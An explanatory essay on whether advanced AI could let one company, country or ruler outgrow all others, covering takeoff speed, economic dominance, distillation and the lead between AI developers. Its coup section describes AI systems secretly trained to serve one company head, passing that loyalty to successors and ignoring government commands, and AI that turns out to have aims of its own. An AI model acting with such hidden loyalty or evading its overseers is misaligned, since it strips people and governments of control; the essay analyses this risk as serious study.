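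*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) warns of a "capital singularity", in which wealth and information end up with very few actors or even one, because any two firms that merged would have more power than they had in total before. If that were generally true of firms today, the share of the top 20 should have risen at least as fast as that of the top few thousand.

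The actual figures are far from this third outcome. The three richest men held about $1 trillion, only about 0.2 percent of the world's roughly $500 trillion in household wealth.

### When wealth buys power and when the state overrules it

A fortune of that size could still matter a great deal if its owner could turn it into political power. The investor Paul Graham, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, fears that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy news media to spread their views. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's three main private television networks when he launched a party in early 1994, and he was prime minister by May. Michael Bloomberg, however, spent more than $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Money seems to buy more political power when it's spent on control of something rivals can't easily match,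 such as most of a country's private television, than when it's spent on advertisements in a crowded contest.

Property is also a legal claim, which courts and police must enforce. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when armed agents arrested him in 2003. His arrest removed a rival to the president, and a state company later took over most of his oil business. In 1911, by contrast, the US Supreme Court broke up Rockefeller's Standard Oil into 34 companies without giving the state control of them. The breakup ended a private monopoly but made Rockefeller richer, because shares in the separate companies soared.

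A government can overrule an owner most easily if the assets are within its borders and its officials don't depend on that owner. A large lead may make a firm an easier target. Patel cites the American government's threat to use emergency production powers against the AI company Anthropic, and thinks such threats would be harder to make if no laboratory were clearly in the lead. But owners can move capital abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier, since a robot factory doesn't need a skilled local workforce. They also expect countries that compete for investment to hesitate to tax it. Owners with many countries to choose from can then bargain with each of them.

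Voters' ability to overrule the rich may also depend on more than the law. Some scholars think democracy spread because factories needed many workers, who could organise and strike. Trammell and Patel reply that people may keep a say in politics if they can still do serious damage, even when nobody needs their labour. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whose response Mowshowitz endorses, expects ordinary people to lose that ability too, because machines would do the fighting. Whoever commanded those machines, whether an owner or a government, could then decide whose property claims to honour.

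## Could advanced AI let one actor outgrow all the others?

Until now, rivals have usually been able to copy a leader's techniques, economies have grown too slowly for a modest lead to become overwhelming, and every ruler has needed soldiers and officials. Advanced AI could weaken all three limits. In the most extreme forecast, the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) gains overwhelming power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect machines to take over much human work without any one country prevailing over the rest.

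### How a short lead could become decisive

Bostrom made the best-known case for dominance in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, the rate at which AI improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while people do the research. Once AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as fast. Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff, and considered takeoffs lasting from minutes to decades.

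A fast takeoff could turn a short lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader on the same path. If AI's abilities double every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable.

Bostrom noted that in past technology races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. He concluded that a takeoff lasting days would probably leave one project far ahead, one lasting decades would probably leave several close together, and one lasting months or years could go either way. An actor with a large lead may not use it to take over. The United States didn't try to take over the world during its four years as the only nuclear power, though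 at first it had too few bombs to do so.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be more gradual. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful, and rivals will have something similar. He therefore expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. That would give followers time to copy the leader and governments time to react.

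Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has replied that a takeoff can be gradual in this sense and still be too fast for followers to keep up. If technology advances at a hundred times its normal pace, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress. A small country with weapons fifty years more advanced could probably defeat a much larger one. The amount of progress the leader makes during its head start therefore matters more than whether takeoff is smooth.

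### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR attributed most of it to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

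Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the pace of progress rose only 1.9-fold. The two figures cover different periods, and people may overrate their own productivity. But researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

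The pace of AI progress depends heavily on that difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's research ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and even an endless series of them would take only 48 months in total. If the work doubles each time, every doubling takes 12 months and growth is exponential. If the work triples, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

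In the accelerating case, physical limits would stop the leader's doublings near the 48th month. A follower six months behind would have completed only about seven doublings by then, however many the leader had completed. But the follower would reach the same limits six months later, so a leader with an enormous advantage might have only half a year to turn it into something more lasting, such as factories or weapons.

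Researchers disagree about which case is realistic. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The writer Ramez Naam adds that AI can so far automate only short parts of the research process. The podcaster Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research, like mathematics, produces results that a machine can check, and that AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. For example, a machine can measure whether a new model predicts unseen text better than its predecessor. One of Patel's critics objects that much of the work is choosing measures that a system can't satisfy by cheating.

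Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful, but in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) still gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that better software alone would set off an intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. In 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that they expected full automation to take three decades. Erdil's median date is now 2040.

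None of this evidence shows that one company will increase its lead over the others. If AI speeds up every company's research by the same factor, they all progress faster, and the leader may stay the same number of months ahead.

### When bigger economies grow faster

A country might also become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Countries have typically doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of the total stay the same, as with the two actors who each grew by 5 percent a year.

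Davidson expects growth to become superexponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can automate physical as well as mental work. Today a country can use its output to build machines, but it can't quickly make more workers to run them. With AGI, it could use its output to make chips and robots that do people's work, including inventing better chips and robots. This added labour would increase output, which could then be used to make still more chips and robots.

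His equation is Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. At any moment the growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Growth followed the same pattern in the race between holders of 60 and 40 units, where each actor gained units at a rate equal to the square of what it held. The table follows two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1.

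| kt | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

The smaller country nearly doubles its output but still becomes insignificant next to the larger one. At kt = 0.5 the larger country's output would be infinite, so the equation must fail before then. But a leader can pull far ahead without infinite growth. Suppose one country's economy is 50 percent larger than another's. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path until output doubles every two years, output will double seven times in those 14 years, and the leader will produce 128 times as much as the follower. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology, output might double in weeks.

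### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Each country in the table depends only on its own output, but real countries trade. If trading partners share the benefits of growth, the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else on its own, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it, since their bloc would be about three times as large. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

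He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly get there, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold around the industrial revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now 1 to 3. Multiplying American output by eight makes the ratio 8 to 3, which gives the United States about 73 percent of the total. For China, which now produces 20 percent of world output, the same calculation gives 67 percent.

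The comparison with Britain is weaker than it looks. Britain's eightfold rise, from 1 to 8 percent of world output, took place between 1500 and 1900 and required it to grow only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. Much of that rise came before the industrial revolution. On the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain had about 3 percent of world output in 1700 and about 9 percent at its peak around 1870. If the United States tripled its output relative to everyone else's, it would produce exactly half of world output, which would reach the threshold but not pass it. Britain also began as a small economy, and other countries copied its methods long before it could come near half of world output.

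But Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land even though its share of world output peaked at 9 percent. A country may gain a great deal of power over others well before it outproduces them all.

A bloc could pass 50 percent of world output without any such growth. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent on Davidson's figures, though the bloc would lose its majority if Canada, with 2 percent, left. It would also be a coalition of independent countries, so its success would not yet put one actor in charge.

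### The cost of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive. But if the loss of trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that produced most of the world's output would still produce most of it. If output later doubled every year or faster, the leader would soon recover its losses. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

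This reply assumes that a break in trade would hurt both sides about equally. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of output and the rest with 40. If the leader lost two-thirds of its output because it lacked some essential machine, and the others lost only half of theirs, each side would have 20 left and the leader would no longer have a majority. Whichever side controls the parts that are hardest to replace has some protection, even if its economy is smaller. ASML could also wait a few months and sell to the leader's nearest rival instead.

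### Copying the leader

Davidson considers technological diffusion the most serious objection. Countries behind the frontier can grow faster than the leader by copying techniques it had to discover, which economists call catch-up growth. This brought Japan and South Korea close to American output per person within a few decades, and it has lifted China's to more than a third of the American level.

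Copying also works in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by adopting and improving methods from American developers. Davidson notes that even the performance graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its output, or buy a robot and take it apart.

If the United States led in AI, its companies would have strong reasons to spread the technology abroad. American AI might supply enormous amounts of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. Competing American firms would therefore sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, and show German workers how to build robots with German machines. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. American owners might still keep much of the profit,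 but the German government could tax what the factories produced.

To outgrow the world, the leader's government would have to forbid many of these sales, even though each one would make the country richer. Davidson thinks this would take a large, well-coordinated effort and would offend many Americans' values. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. Americans already disagree about these controls. According to Understanding AI's *The five most important debates in AI right now*, supporters say China has spent more than $200 billion trying and failing to build its own chip industry, while opponents say refusing to sell makes American companies poorer and undermines America's long-term leadership.

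Kokotajlo objected that copying happens at human speed. If AI makes the leader's economy advance a hundred times faster, human engineers abroad still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it is obsolete. He also expects fewer secrets to leak, because when AI systems do the research, no human employee needs to know the important details, so spies have nobody to recruit. A leader with better AI should also be harder to hack. Kokotajlo thinks that with a head start of months or years, even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

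Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, since followers would have AI of their own. Copying should be easier than inventing, because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo replied that the followers' AI would be much worse at the crucial time.

Kokotajlo and Davidson agree about more than it first appears. How far a follower falls behind depends on how long copying takes compared with how long the leader takes to double its output. Suppose a follower is five years behind an otherwise identical leader whose output doubles every 25 years. The follower produces 87 percent as much. If the leader's output starts to double every year and copying still takes five years, the follower produces only 3 percent as much. If copying speeds up as much as growth does, the delay shrinks to about ten weeks and the follower is back at 87 percent. So Kokotajlo is right if followers have to rely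 on people or on much weaker AI, and Davidson is right if they can buy, build or steal AI nearly as good as the leader's.

Theft might quickly close the gap between a leading AI developer and its rivals. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who now takes a very rapid takeoff seriously, says that security at the leading laboratories is too weak to protect what they may soon build. He sees a good chance that very powerful systems, or the techniques for making them, would leak or be stolen if a company delayed using them. Stealing a finished model closes most of the gap at once if the thief has enough chips to run it, while learning one technique closes only part of it.

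### What the winning bloc would do next

If a majority can outgrow a minority once, a majority of the remaining group can do so again. Suppose 100 people control equal parts of the economy, and 51 of them trade only with one another until the other 49 are insignificant. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. If such splits continue, two people are left, neither with more than half. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first group of 51, just as members of a junta refuse to help an ally who could remove them later.

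Davidson finds two answers to this objection especially convincing. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might trust that no part of it would later find an equally strong reason to break away. And a single country's government can stop one half of its economy from abandoning the other. The risk might not deter everyone anyway, since people stage coups even though doing so sets a precedent for their own removal.

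He also suggests that AI might let members of the winning bloc make binding promises never to split. But if so, weaker countries could probably use AI to make binding promises too, and then ally against the leader without fearing one another.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined. Davidson therefore considers whether a leader could seize the solar system's resources while it had a temporary advantage.

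Expanding into space would increase the leader's share only if it captured a larger share of the new resources than it already held on Earth. If a country with 60 percent of world output captured 60 percent of the new resources, its share would stay the same. If it got there first and could keep others out, it might take more than 90 percent. Nobody knows which outcome is more realistic. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over any part of space, but somebody would have to be able to enforce it. Other countries that saw what was at stake might also try to stop the leader before it expanded into space.

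Even if countries divided the solar system in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become lasting. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output only because its technology is better. Once it runs out of things to invent, the others will catch up. But if it has already taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources, catching up in technology will not give the others an equal share.

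### Could a single company do it?

A company is better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse trades that would help its rivals. In Davidson's scenario, one company automates AI research first and then defends its monopoly by buying up most of the world's chips, lobbying the government or sabotaging competitors. The company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour but would still need factories, machines and raw materials.

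The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To outgrow the rest of the world in that time, it would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years to reach $400 trillion, and everyone else's capital would be growing too. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, because a company that had first used AI to improve its own software would have AI much more capable than AGI. He still considers the outcome unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to intervene against a company gaining so much industrial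 power.

### Would the others stand by?

Davidson deliberately leaves out military responses. But a country that expected to become insignificant could threaten war while it was still able to, and even a poor country can make that threat if it has nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to him that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either. A larger economy is not enough to control a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

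Davidson acknowledged the omission and replied that an enormous economic lead would bring a technological one, which would probably allow the leader to disable its rivals' nuclear forces eventually. The dominance doctrine relies on similar hopes. According to Amadori and colleagues, its supporters expect capabilities that include missile defences and cyberattacks that could prevent retaliation. Any country that feared losing its deterrent this way would have a reason to act early, and the leader could not easily reassure it by promising to leave that deterrent alone.

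But acting early takes time, and a fast takeoff might not allow enough of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the technological and political events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Governments would have AI advisers, but parliaments, elections and alliance negotiations depend on people and fixed schedules. If an alliance took three years to negotiate, the world would go through thirty years' worth of change in the meantime.

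### Why many economists expect slower growth

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. One reason is that the slowest tasks limit the overall pace. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work on a new drug instantly, and the other 10 percent consists of clinical trials that take as long as before. Developing the drug becomes ten times faster, and further progress in AI makes no difference until somebody shortens the trials. If the whole economy worked this way, output might rise tenfold over 20 years, or by about 12 percent a year, and then level off. That growth would be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would not keep accelerating.

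Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He based this on the tasks AI could perform at the time, so the estimate is a poor guide to systems that can do research or run factories. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, offers a more lasting reason for caution. Technologies such as electricity have usually raised productivity quickly in one place after another, and each local boom has then ended. Output may therefore rise unevenly even if AI's abilities improve smoothly.

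The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that people should think of AI as a normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Much of the disagreement about growth is over whether machines will eventually do all the work needed to make more machines. If people remain essential to even a small part of that work, the number of people will limit growth.

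Slower growth would make it much harder, though not impossible, for one country to outgrow the rest. If the United States grew by 5 percent a year and everyone else by 3 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 50 percent in about 55 years. But it would have to stay ahead throughout, while others copied its technology and made alliances.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Advanced AI could also concentrate power inside a country, whether or not that country outgrew the others. Rulers have depended on other people's cooperation. Soldiers refused to protect Ceaușescu, and Charles I needed taxes that only Parliament would grant. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove this dependence if it surpassed the best human experts in skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic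 planning and hacking. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and established democracies are also at risk.

A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the head of state personally instead of the law. Without such systems, someone planning a coup has to persuade many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot. Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent.

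A thousand copies of one AI model will tend to make the same choice, whereas a thousand soldiers can each decide for themselves. All the copies may refuse unlawful orders if the developers have trained the model to do so and the training works, or they may all obey one person if somebody has trained the model to do that. The protection that once came from thousands of separate consciences would then depend on a few decisions about training and on who could check them.

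Those checks could fail if the loyalty were secret. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a scenario in which the head of an AI company instructs its systems to serve him without anyone else knowing. Because these systems help build their successors, each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. The company is far enough ahead to be one of the few suppliers that governments can use, so its systems spread through the armed forces and the civil service. The company head can then order the systems to seize control, or just to ignore certain government commands.

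Plotters could also keep the best AI for themselves. A small group with exclusive access to AI that was superhuman at strategy and hacking would have an advantage over a government that had to rely on people or weaker systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat this as a separate danger, because it could help a group seize power even if nobody had tampered with the government's own AI.

Hadshar also expects wealth to produce power more quickly. Today a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations become hard to manage. Copies of an AI system would do almost any kind of work and would probably coordinate better than people. Money could then buy labour almost at once, although a chip shortage would slow this down. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar suggests that a few companies might come to make the important political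 decisions this way without a coup, while elections continued but mattered less and less.

A ruler with an AI workforce would still depend on people to build the chips, supply the electricity and maintain the data centres, at least until robots can do it. Rivals in the army, the courts or other companies may also have capable AI, and could use it to uncover a plot to seize power. The plotters would also have to trust AI systems that they may not fully understand. If they gave those systems control of the army and the systems turned out to have aims of their own, the plotters would have no soldiers to send against them.

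A successful coup in the country that led in AI would also make economic dominance easier. Davidson doubted that the United States could stop its companies from spreading its technology, because a free country with competing firms is hard to coordinate. A small group whose AI ran the government and much of the economy could forbid companies from selling the technology.

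## Is the lead in AI widening or closing?

One developer or country could outgrow the rest only if its lead in AI grew, or if progress became so fast that a lead of a few months mattered far more than it does now. As of early December 2026, no developer or country has a steadily growing lead in publicly available models. The top companies also have stronger unreleased models, and outsiders know much less about how those compare.

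### First place keeps changing hands

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, OpenAI led in January 2026 with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on 9 June with a four-point lead. By 17 July the lead had shrunk to one point, with Anthropic on 60, OpenAI on 59 and the Chinese company Moonshot on 57. The number of developers with a model above 50 rose from two in early June to six by mid-July. After Artificial Analysis changed its tests in September, Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53, and Google had no model in the top six. In November Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

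OpenAI had the best model in January but had lost first place by June, which suggests that having the best model does not make the next improvement much easier. A year is too short to rule out a weaker feedback effect, and Anthropic's current lead could be the start of one.

Anthropic's rise can also be explained without feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of LessWrong comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rose by a similar factor in late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so once both had sped up, it caught up and took the lead. Perhaps Anthropic got the full benefit of the same method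 a year later.

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. METR accepts that a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but doesn't think a breakthrough can explain why it has lasted. More data should help settle this, because a breakthrough would raise the pace of progress once, while feedback from using AI to improve AI would keep raising it. nostalgebraist sees progress following a roughly straight line since late 2025, but there are few models to plot.

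### How many months the followers trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and their lag behind closed models is the usual measure of how fast AI capabilities spread.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the days between the release of a model's weights and the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed version of Artificial Analysis's index. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives some of his results: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon's Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

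This method measures the gap on the day a follower releases a better model, when the gap is smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 368 points to 337. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag on release day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026.

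The measured gap depends on whether the test is public or private. Questions from public tests circulate online, so developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private tests probably give a better estimate of the gap on tasks that models haven't been trained for.

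Estimates disagree on whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model, and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports figures from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, that show the gap widening. The average difference in test scores grew from near zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek's R1, to 3.3 percentage points in mid-2026. V3 and R1 came out about a month apart, and the trend can look quite different depending on which one it starts from. Epoch AI's estimate has barely changed, from three months to four.

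Mozilla also calculated how fast open and closed models are improving, using the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which are 4.4 months ahead. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the date would change a lot if either doubling time were slightly different.

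These figures don't exactly measure China's lag behind the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 before it released the weights. People who can download a model may also still be unable to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it needs 64 or more specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip was 23 points below the top. Open models as large as Kimi K3 therefore help governments and large companies keep up with the leader much more than they help ordinary citizens keep up with their government.

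### Learning from the leader's answers

Followers can narrow the gap by distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers. The leader may have needed months of expensive trial and error to build the stronger model, while the follower pays only for the queries and the training. But distillation can't by itself put a follower ahead, because the answers are only as good as the model that produced them.

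In September 2026 The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Sources disagree on how much this has helped them. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cited an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks with the United States, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

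DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence for the second view. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it and must have worked out much of the method itself. That was nearly two years ago, and the companies accused in 2026 may rely more heavily on distillation.

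Followers can distill a leader's model only if they have access to it. If distillation explains most of their progress, a leader that stops selling its best model will soon pull away. Withholding the model will slow followers much less if they mostly depend on their own research.

Efforts to restrict Chinese models have met resistance inside the United States. In late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House stepped up its accusations and hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, 235 companies soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed a day later. Anthropic, which has long argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards, was not among the first signatories.

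### Faster progress at the frontier

The strongest sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the loss on the company's own code falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when this loss reached about 0.76.

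Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, so OpenAI now makes what used to be a year's progress in less than two months. Some of this acceleration may be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

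OpenAI attributes most of the steeper fall to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, so the fall is not yet evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models, and that a flood of AI-made advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

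Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

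| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in ability. So the sevenfold change in loss needn't mean a sevenfold change in anything users would notice, and two indexes of ability show no such break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

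The evidence from Anthropic also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that its index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its models can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than test-based forecasts implied.

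More importantly for the distribution of power, METR's study covered only one company. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI, Google or Moonshot. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on different text, so we can't tell from their loss curves which is ahead.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A better model would attract more users, whose feedback would improve it further. Developers that release their models' weights miss much of this feedback because they don't see most of what people do with the models.

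### Models the public can't use

Public comparisons understate the gap if the leader holds its models back longer than its followers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026. Suppose a rival had finished an equally good model in September and released it in October. The public gap would have been four months (June to October), but the real gap would have been seven (February to September).

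In November Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that researchers have not found reliable ways to control these models in internal tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says that staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A company that kept its best model internal would prevent rivals from distilling it while its own researchers continued to use it.

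Estimates of the size of this hidden lead vary widely. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that were better than anything on sale, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended between July and October. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) compared two internal versions with public models of the same date and found them only about three weeks of progress ahead. The newest internal model scored higher, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's report, which may have closed some of that gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still explain Anthropic's record as a single jump with Mythos, but the internal models make that explanation much harder to believe.

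Secrecy also slows copying. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the company's redactions to METR's report partly by arguing that the details could give others a road map for going faster.

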